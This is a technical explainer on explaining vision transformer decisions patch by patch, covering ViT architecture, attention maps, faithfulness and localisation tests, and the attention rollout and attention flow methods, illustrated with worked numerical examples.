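# Explaining vision transformer decisions patch by patch with self-attention

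## How a vision transformer classifies patches and how patch explanations are tested

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies images after cutting them into small squares, or patches. The standard version comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It adapts the transformer, a network for translating text from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), by feeding it patches instead of words. The network outputs a probability for each class but doesn't explain it. A patch explanation tries to do so by scoring each patch on how much the classification depended on it. Engineers can use the scores to debug a model or check it for bias.

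There are many ways to compute such scores, and most use values from a particular place inside the network. The network's layout therefore matters more here than it would in a general introduction.

### From pixels to a class score

Patch explanations are usually tested on ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16×16 pixels. Although the model is now old, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) still include it in their benchmark of eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, partly because it is the only one with a class token whose attention they can read.

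Cutting a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16 squares gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. Each 16×16 patch contains 768 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, a step called linear projection, to produce the patch's token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-B/16 the token also has 768 entries, but the two sizes need not match; the Large model's tokens have 1,024.

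The network adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. Attention ignores order, so without these embeddings the model would classify an image the same way if its patches were shuffled. The embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, patches that are close together tend to have similar embeddings.

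One more token joins the 196. This is the class token, written [CLS], and it starts from the same learned vector for every image, so at the outset it contains nothing about the picture. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer does two things in turn:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

z stands for the 197 token vectors that enter the layer and z″ for those that leave it. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token. MSA is multi-head self-attention, through which tokens exchange information. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, using the same weights for all tokens. Since the normalisation also works token by token, attention is the only place in the model where information can pass from one patch to another.

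The "+ z" and "+ z′" terms are residual connections, which add a step's input to its output. Each step therefore adds to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. A method that traces information through the layers has to account for these connections as well as for attention.

After layer 12, the model normalises the class token's vector and passes it to the classifier, which after fine-tuning is a single linear layer. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, that layer produces 1,000 class scores, and a final formula turns them into probabilities. The 197 tokens' vectors after layer 12 are called their output embeddings. The classifier uses only the class token's output embedding, not those of the 196 patches.

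A patch can therefore affect the prediction only if some of its content reaches the class token through attention, either directly or through other patches. The last opportunity is the attention step of layer 12, which uses the patch tokens from layer 11, so layer 12's updates to the patch tokens don't affect the prediction.

### Queries, keys and values

Inside an attention step, the layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j serve only to set a weight. The layer takes their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up), and a large result means that token i will take much from token j. The value is the content that gets transferred. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

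A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key. A is the attention matrix. With 197 tokens it has 197 rows and 197 columns, and row i gives the weights with which token i reads from every token, itself included. Row i of the output is the sum of all the value vectors under those weights. What token i receives from token j therefore depends on the weight and on the value together.

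Softmax makes each row sum to 1. It raises e to each score in the row and divides the results by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The row must therefore distribute its full weight even if no patch in the image is useful to that token.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In ViT-B/16, d = 64, so a typical score would be around 8 in size without the division. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on a single token, leaving very small gradients for training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

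One attention matrix gives each token only one weighted average, so each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer. The layer joins their outputs, which restores the full width of 768, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Across 12 layers, the model computes 144 attention matrices for a single image, containing about 5.6 million attention weights. Any explanation built on attention has to reduce these to 196 numbers, one per patch.

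In layer 12, only the class token's row of attention weights in each head influences the prediction, while in earlier layers every row matters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance across the image between tokens that exchange information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend only to nearby patches. A patch's token therefore picks up information from other parts of the image as it passes through the layers, and researchers dispute how well it still describes its own patch at the end.

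### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each patch or pixel a score meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. For ViT-B/16, a patch-level map is a 14×14 grid. Researchers usually enlarge it to 224×224 by interpolation and lay it over the photograph as a heatmap. The heatmap looks smoother and more precise than the underlying scores, which each cover a 16×16-pixel patch. Smaller patches give a finer grid, but halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens and makes each attention matrix about sixteen times larger.

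Many methods for making these maps use gradients. The gradient of a class score is the set of its partial derivatives with respect to chosen numbers in the network, such as the pixels or the attention weights. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when only that number changes slightly.

Each map is meant to explain a particular class, which matters when a photograph contains both an elephant and a zebra. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) and Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* both use such a picture. A class-specific method produces one map for "elephant", with high scores on the elephant, and a different map for "zebra". A class-agnostic method produces the same map for both. That map may separate the animals from the background well, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "zebra". Attention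 weights alone can only give a class-agnostic map, because the network computes them before the class scores, and they stay the same whichever class is being explained.

A map can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, or by its localisation, which is how well it overlaps the object that people have marked in the image. Tests exist for both, and the same map can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road to classify the image as a car, a faithful map should highlight some of the road, but doing so would lower its score when it is compared with a box around the car. Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness or localisation should count for more.

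### Removing and restoring parts of the image

There is no known list of the patches a model actually used, so tests measure the faithfulness of an explanation indirectly. They remove the patches that the map marks as important and check whether the prediction gets worse.

In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the experimenter removes a fixed number of pixels at each step, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels that mattered, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower result is better.

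Suppose an image has only four patches, A, B, C and D, and the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9. One map ranks them A, B, C, D. Another ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Removing patches in each order gives:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each step removes a quarter of the image, so the area under a curve is 0.25 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. For the first order that is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2875, or 0.29. For the second it is 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.25) = 0.6625, or 0.66. The first map scores much better, as it should, because removing A alone cuts the model's confidence by more than half.

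In the table, removing patch B lowers the probability by 0.3 when patch A is still present, but by only 0.2 when A has already been removed. B therefore has no single contribution, because its effect depends on which other patches are in the image. A deletion score measures the quality of the whole ranking and can't show that the individual patch scores are correct.

In the insertion test, the experimenter starts from an image without detail, restores pixels in order of importance and again records the probability. With a good map the probability rises early, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the starting image were the same as the end point of deletion, inserting A, B, C, D would give the second row of the table in reverse, with the same area of 0.66. In practice the two tests use different filler. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but begin insertion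 from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They worried that restoring pixels on a plain background could introduce misleading evidence, such as an oval region that the classifier labels "balloon". They found blur of little use for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The choice of filler is a weakness of these tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine fillers on a vision transformer and judged deletion too dependent on the choice to be reliable, and insertion only slightly more stable. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues guard against this by running both tests with four fillers (blur, random values, black and the mean colour). They also point out that a transformer accepts any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch's token without replacing it. They use this to build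 their maps, but their deletion and insertion tests still paint over pixels.

Positive and negative perturbation apply the same idea to a whole dataset. Chefer and colleagues mask pixels across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and track the model's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class ranks first. They then compute the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels removed. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scored pixels first, so accuracy should fall steeply and a smaller area is better. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scored pixels first. If the map is right, those pixels hardly matter, so accuracy should stay high and a larger area is better. Accuracy is less sensitive than probability. In the four-patch example, removing patch A lowers the class's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, but the image still counts as correct if no other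 class exceeds 0.4.

Experimenters can run each perturbation test on maps for the predicted class or the correct class. These classes differ when the model is wrong. A class-agnostic method gives the same map for both, while a class-specific method should benefit from being given the correct class.

Recent papers still use these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports all four for ViT-B/16, along with two differences, insertion minus deletion and negative minus positive, for which higher is better. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets whole patches to zero, one at a time, going through all 196 in both orders, and subtracts one area from the other. For the four-patch image, that difference would be 0.66 − 0.29, or about 0.37, in favour of the first map.

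However, the same test name can mean different things in different papers. *DAVE* (2026) evaluates its maps with "pixel deletion" curves and treats a higher area under the curve as better, the opposite of the convention in *RISE*. This makes sense if *DAVE* removes unimportant pixels first, which would make its test closer to negative perturbation. Anyone comparing deletion scores between papers first has to check the order in which pixels were removed.

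### Comparing a map with the object

Localisation tests use outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects as the correct answers. Higher scores are better on all of these tests.

A segmentation mask labels every pixel as object or background. To compare an explanation map with it, the experimenter applies a threshold that turns the map into the same kind of mask. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both masks mark as object divided by the area that at least one of them marks as object. Mean IoU is an average of such ratios.

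Pixel accuracy and IoU can differ widely for the same map. Suppose the object covers 40 of the 196 patches, the map marks 50, and 30 of those lie on the object. The union is 60 patches, so the IoU is 0.5. Pixel accuracy is 0.85, because the 136 patches that neither mask marks also count as agreement. A map that marked nothing would score 0.80 on accuracy and 0 on IoU.

Chefer and colleagues use both measures on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images from 445 categories, and threshold each map at its mean value. They also report mean average precision (mAP), which uses the raw scores without a threshold and is higher when a map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

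Jaccard similarity is another name for IoU, used mostly in work on attention maps, following *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). That paper introduced DINO, a way of training vision transformers without labels. It uses a different threshold, building the mask from the patches that together hold 60% of the attention. It also reports the best head for each model, which favours attention, since someone looking at a new image without a ground-truth mask couldn't know which head to pick.

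The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, is a much less demanding test. It uses only the highest point of the map, so the map doesn't have to cover the object. The map scores a hit if that point lies on an object of the class in question, with a tolerance of 15 pixels in the original version. The final score is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over classes.

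A map can therefore score well without being informative. On one of the original test sets, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%. Nishankar and colleagues calculate that a random point on their images would score 59% with bounding boxes as the target, because the boxes are so large. To address this, Englebert and colleagues exclude every image whose box covers more than half the picture, which removes 2,892 of their 5,000. Nishankar's group prefer to measure the share of the map's total score that falls inside the exact outline of the object. An uninformative map would get about 18% on this measure, which leaves far more room to tell methods apart.

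### Where the evidence is

Patch explanation methods differ in where they look for evidence in this process. The most direct method uses the class token's row of attention in the last layer, on the assumption that the decision rested on the patches with large weights. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to trace information back to its source patches, because each token in the last layer already carries information from many patches. Chefer and colleagues treat attention weights as only one part of the computation, and combine the weights' gradients with relevance scores passed back from the class being explained. Others, including Petsiuk and colleagues and Englebert and colleagues, remove patches and measure how the prediction changes, which doesn't require interpreting the attention weights.

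*Adversarial Normalization* (Choi, Jin and Han, 2023) assigns a class, or "background", to each patch separately, based on that patch's output embedding. The method relies on the embedding retaining information about the image at the patch's location, which Choi and colleagues argue it does. An ordinary ViT-B/16 computes the same 196 embeddings in its last layer but never passes them to the classifier.

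## Reading the class token's attention map directly

The simplest patch explanation is the class token's attention in the last layer. The argument for it is that the class token receives information about the image only through attention, and the classifier uses only the token's final vector. The token's row in the last attention matrix therefore gives the weights for the final transfer of information before the decision. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that softmax also makes the patches compete, since one can gain weight only if others lose it.

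Researchers still use these maps. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that searches space-telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Its developers overlay the map from the last layer on each image to show how much attention the class token gave each patch when the model computed the image's score.

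### Making the map

For ViT-B/16 the procedure is:

1. Run the image through the model once and keep the 12 attention matrices of layer 12, one per head.
2. Take the class token's row from each matrix and drop the class token's own entry, which leaves 196 weights.
3. Arrange the 196 weights in the 14×14 grid of the patches.
4. Combine the 12 grids into one, or pick a single head.
5. Enlarge the grid to 224×224 and lay it over the photograph.

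Dropping the class token's own entry can hide how little weight the patches received. If the class token put 0.7 of its weight on itself, the patches shared only 0.3, but most plotting software stretches the colours to fill the available range, so the heatmap looks as vivid as it would if the patches had shared more.

The way step 4 combines the heads can change the ranking of patches. *AstroVink* averages them, while Dallain and colleagues take the largest value at each position. Suppose one head gives patch A a weight of 0.24 and the other eleven give it 0, while all twelve give patch B 0.03. The averages are 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B, so B ranks higher. With the maximum, A ranks higher, at 0.24 against 0.03. The layer does neither when it combines the heads' outputs, so the model's computation gives no reason to prefer either choice.

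### Object outlines without labels

The best-known result in favour of these maps comes from the 2021 DINO paper, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO trains without labels, using two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same photograph. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The teacher gets only large crops but the student gets small ones too, so it must learn to predict from a small part of the picture what the teacher outputs from most of it.

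Even so, the class token's last-layer attention in the trained network outlines objects. Different heads pick out different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. The paper compares the maps with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of photographs, using Jaccard similarity in percent:

| Training | 16×16 patches (ViT-S/16) | 8×8 patches (ViT-S/8) |
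|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Random baseline | 22.0 | 21.8 |

ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B. The supervised ViT-S with 8×8 patches, which was trained on labelled photographs, produces attention maps that are barely better than the random baseline.

A follow-up, *Teaching Matters* (2022), found a similar split on other images. In the later layers, attention maps from supervised models and from CLIP, which learns from captioned images, fitted objects much worse than maps from self-supervised models. Three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) could produce maps about as good as DINO's. Averaging the patch tokens' attention rows also worked about as well as using the class token's row, so the outlines aren't unique to the class token.

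A DINO map can't explain a class decision, however well it fits the object, because the network does not predict classes. One can turn DINO into a classifier by freezing the network and training a linear layer on top. But the map for a given photograph would be the same whether that layer sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes or just into indoor and outdoor scenes.

A faithful attention map can extend beyond the object, so the poor outlines from supervised models don't prove that their maps are unfaithful. But those outlines do mean that we can infer little about the attention maps of ordinary classifiers from DINO's attractive pictures.

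Dallain and colleagues tested whether the attended regions help with classification. They revealed a square of 3×3 patches around the highest point of DINO's map, blocked out that part of the map, and repeated this at the next peak until they had placed ten squares. After each step, a classifier built on the same DINO model labelled the image from the revealed patches alone. Accuracy rose much faster than with randomly placed squares, even though the attention-guided squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the image. The model recovered most of its full-image accuracy with less than half of the pixels visible. Squares placed using maps from the first layer did worse than randomly placed ones.

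This is close to an insertion test and is strong evidence that the map finds informative patches, but those patches are informative for other networks too. Dallain's group gave single 48×48-pixel crops, about 2% of the image, to ResNet-50, a convolutional network with a quite different design. ResNet-50 was most accurate on the crops that DINO's attention selected, ahead of crops from two models of what catches the human eye. So DINO's attention finds parts of an image that help identify it, but a different network's accuracy on those parts can't show what DINO's own classifier relied on.

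### What the weights leave out

What the class token receives from a patch is the attention weight multiplied by the patch's value vector. The map shows only the weight. Suppose a head reads from two patches, with value vectors of just two numbers:

| Patch | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

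A scores four times as high as B on the attention map, but B contributes 25 times as much as A to the class token.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that this happens in BERT, a transformer for text. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, receive very large attention weights, yet changing those weights made no difference to the model's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each token's vector after the value and output matrices, and found that separators with large weights tended to have short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). The large weights and short vectors largely cancel out, so a head can add almost nothing even though softmax makes its weights sum to one.

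For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the cancellation mostly affects special tokens and punctuation. Images have no separators, but certain background patches with unusually large token vectors may be their counterpart in vision transformers. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) notes that earlier work found artefacts in the attention maps of both supervised and self-supervised models.

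Measuring the length of each contribution still wouldn't make the map class-specific. Suppose a classifier used the two numbers in the example directly, with weights (0.6, 0.8) for "elephant" and (0.8, −0.6) for "zebra". Patch B would add 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 to the elephant score and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 to the zebra score, but its attention weight is 0.2 for both classes. Methods that distinguish between classes usually do so with gradients of the class score.

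The last row also omits everything that happened in layers 1 to 11. By layer 12, the token for the top-left patch contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a large weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that the top-left corner mattered. The class token also collects information in every earlier layer, and the residual connections carry it forward, so a patch could make its main contribution in layer 6 and have a weight near zero in layer 12.

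Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the layers, but test results are mixed on whether it helps. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a small vision transformer to classify wafer maps, which are diagrams of the faulty chips on a silicon wafer. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the last-layer row scored 0.367, rollout 0.211 and a random order about 0.48. The last-layer row therefore contained information about what the model used, but rollout contained more. On photographs of manufactured objects with defects, the last-layer row came last at 0.857, behind rollout (0.770) and the masking method RISE (0.656).

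On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the order was reversed. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) reports better scores for last-layer attention than for rollout on both deletion (0.706 against 0.814) and insertion (0.949 against 0.914). Some of the disagreement could come from the tests. Jia and colleagues ranked model families, each paired with its usual explanation method, and the ranking reversed when they replaced deleted pixels with blur instead of zeros.

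### The dispute from language models

Much of the argument over attention maps comes from two papers about text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running state for each position. A single attention layer then averages these states to make a prediction.

They first checked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients or the effect of leaving the word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both.

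Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights of a trained network while keeping everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction the same, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts, though much less often when the network identified diabetes in hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis. They therefore argue that one can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words.

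Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights that someone has substituted by hand for a single text don't belong to any model that training could have produced. They ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained networks that had to weight every word equally. On the two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, hardly dropped (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). Attention did almost nothing there, so they considered these datasets useless for settling the question.
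- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same network eight times to see how much attention varies anyway. For film-review sentences it was fairly stable, but for patients without diabetes it already varied a lot, which made the altered weights less surprising.
- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with those of the original network.
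- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, although for a given change in the predictions its attention couldn't move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's altered weights had. When the simple network used the adversary's weights for film reviews, its score fell to 0.700.

Many sets of weights can give nearly the same weighted average, especially if the states being averaged are similar. Jain and Wallace's alternatives show that the prediction doesn't determine the weights, but not that the weights the network used had no influence. The reuse test, in turn, doesn't show that the original network relied on its weights. Weights that help another network must mark informative words, but the original network may still have relied on something else. The ResNet-50 experiment has the same limitation.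 Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention can provide *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, and they concede that anyone who wants a single faithful account should be cautious.

Neither pair tested a transformer, so the shuffling result may not hold for one. Jain and Wallace's contrast between the two kinds of network seems more relevant to images. They suspected that attention matched the other measures poorly in recurrent networks because each state already mixes information from many words, while the heatmap assigns that state's weight to just one. In ViT-B/16, a patch token has been mixed with other tokens eleven times before the last attention step. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative visualisations.

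### Filtering out weak attention

A more recent defence comes from Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*. They argue that attention is a useful signal buried in noise, and that averaging the heads makes the problem worse because flat heads dilute the informative ones. Their method, RFEM, is a filtered version of rollout. It combines the attention matrices across layers separately for each head number, which gives 12 combined matrices for ViT-B/16. For each of these it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the entries and applies a threshold:

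threshold = mean + K × standard deviation

Entries at or above the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. If the mean is 0.005, the standard deviation 0.004 and K = 1, the threshold is 0.009, so entries of 0.012 and 0.05 both become 1. RFEM then multiplies each filtered matrix by the largest entry it had before filtering, adds the 12 matrices together and takes the class token's row. Values of K between 0.5 and 1 generally worked best.

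Following a single head number through the network is hard to justify because it doesn't trace a separate stream of information. Each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next.

RFEM-Class, a second version, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients first. Ayyar and colleagues compared both with plain rollout and with SAW, an earlier method that adds gradients to rollout without a filter. These are the results on photographs of Mexican buildings, for which they also had records of where people looked:

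| Method | Filter | Gradients | Correlation with gaze (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | no | no | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| RFEM | yes | no | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| SAW | no | yes | 0.458 | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| RFEM-Class | yes | yes | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.878 |

Filtering improves every score, with or without gradients, but it reduces the deletion score by only 0.01 to 0.02, while gradients reduce it by 0.04 to 0.05. On SALICON, which has more crowded scenes, filtering barely changed rollout's deletion score (0.324 before, 0.323 after).

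Each method was scored on 5,000 ImageNet images by subtracting the area under the deletion curve when the most important regions are removed first from the area when the least important are removed first. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, while a map that highlights the centre of every image scored 1.26. RFEM beat plain rollout, but AttnLRP, which passes relevance back from the class score, beat both versions of RFEM. RFEM took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP.

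Ayyar and colleagues think agreement with human gaze should matter more than other criteria because explanations are meant for people. The gaze records come from volunteers asked to identify a building's architectural style, so they show which parts people found useful for that task, not which parts the model used. The comparisons also leave out the plain last-layer row, so the gains are evidence for filtering rollout but don't show how well that simpler map would have done.

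## Tracing attention through the layers as a random walk

Tokens mix in every layer, so the class token's attention in the last layer shows which mixtures it read from, but not where in the image their content came from. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) view attention weights as a useful record of how information moves, as long as they are followed through every layer back to the input. They proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow.

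More recently, Jia and colleagues argue for rollout because it uses the matrices that route information while the model runs, whereas gradient methods approximate importance from outside. They therefore expect it to suit a standard vision transformer, though they concede that the model never computes a rollout itself. In their own control experiment on wafer maps, however, the masking method RISE outperformed rollout without using the model's internals. Its deletion score was about 0.1, roughly half of rollout's.

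### Deriving attention rollout

Rollout starts from a simplified layer. Leave out the MLP, the normalisation and the value and output matrices, and average the heads into one attention matrix A. Attention then adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens:

z′ = Az + z = (A + I)z

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and here it represents the residual connection. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve everything:

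Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

To combine the layers of ViT-B/16, multiply their matrices, with the first layer on the right:

R = Â₁₂ Â₁₁ … Â₂ Â₁

Each row of R still sums to 1. The class token's row has 197 entries, and dropping the class token's own entry leaves a score for each of the 196 patches. If the network consisted of these simplified layers, the class token's final vector would equal the sum of the input tokens weighted by this row, up to a constant factor.

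Since the rows of R are probabilities, we can also read R as a random walk. A walker starts at the class token after layer 12 and goes down one layer at a time. At each layer it tosses a fair coin. On heads it stays at the same token, which corresponds to the residual connection. On tails it picks a token at random, using the current token's attention weights as the probabilities. A patch's rollout score is the chance that the walker is there when it reaches the input. The walk is a Markov chain because each step depends only on where the walker is now, though the probabilities change from layer to layer.

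The coin has a large effect on the result. Half of all walkers first follow an attention weight in layer 12, another quarter in layer 11 and an eighth in layer 10. Only one in 16 gets below layer 9 without following one. Rollout therefore gives little credit to what the class token read from patches in the early layers, unless the class token later attends strongly to itself. This discount comes entirely from the choice of a fair coin and isn't supported by any measurement of the network.

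### An example with three tokens

Take a class token, two patches P1 and P2, and two layers. In the upper layer only the class token's row matters.

| Attention from | to CLS | to P1 | to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper layer, CLS | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lower layer, CLS | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lower layer, P1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lower layer, P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The raw attention map gives P1 four times as much weight as P2. But in the lower layer, P1's token put 80% of its attention on P2, so some of the content the class token later received from P1's token came from P2.

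With the residual connection included, the upper row becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the lower rows become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). The walker can be at any of three tokens between the layers:

| Token between the layers | Chance of being there | Ends at CLS | Ends at P1 | Ends at P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| P2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
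| Total | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Rollout gives (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) and so narrowly favours P2.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same network of tokens and layers but treats each attention weight as the capacity of a connection. A patch's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could run from the final class token to that patch without exceeding any capacity. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, whereas in attention flow the smallest weight limits how much the path can carry. A path with weights 0.4 and 0.6 contributes 0.24 to rollout but can carry a flow of 0.4.

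In the example, P1 can receive 0.2 through the class token and 0.4 through its own token, for a total of 0.6. P2 can receive 0.2 through the class token, 0.4 through P1 and 0.1 through its own token, for a total of 0.7. Flow therefore also ranks P2 first. We can add the values here because no two paths to the same patch share a connection. In deeper networks, paths do share connections, so calculating the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

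Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout's scores are more concentrated. They considered flow more reliable, since rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate when the calculation leaves out so much of the model.

Flow takes far more computation than rollout, however. With L layers and n tokens, the running time grows with L·n² for rollout and L²·n⁴ for flow. For ViT-B/16, those expressions come to about 466,000 and 217 billion, though they describe growth rates and aren't exact counts of operations. Doubling the number of tokens makes rollout about 4 times slower and flow about 16 times slower. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments on images because of the computation it requires.

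Researchers also disagree about what the flow values mean. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that within a layer the values are Shapley values, which divide credit among the players in a game in a way that satisfies several fairness conditions. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, replied that a maximum flow often isn't unique, so it can't define a single fair division.

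In the three-token example, the maximum flow from the class token to all the inputs at once is not unique. Its total is 1, but it can be split as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which favours P1, or as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which favours P2. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that singles out one solution. Computing a separate maximum for each patch, as above, also gives definite scores, but they no longer sum to 1 because the separate flows reuse the same pipes.

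### Tests on language models

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on text. They trained a small six-layer transformer with a class token to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

For comparison they used blank-out scores, which they got by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation with these scores over 2,000 test samples:

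| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. The gap is smaller for agreement with input gradients, which is 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

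In the first column, raw attention in layer 1 scored 0.69, almost as high as rollout through all six layers, and it needs no tracing because the tokens haven't mixed yet. Rollout in that layer differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the class token's own entry. This can't change how the words rank against each other, so rollout's lower score of 0.32 presumably comes from the class token moving up the ranking.

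The result also didn't carry over well to a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on film-review sentences. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low for their order to matter much.

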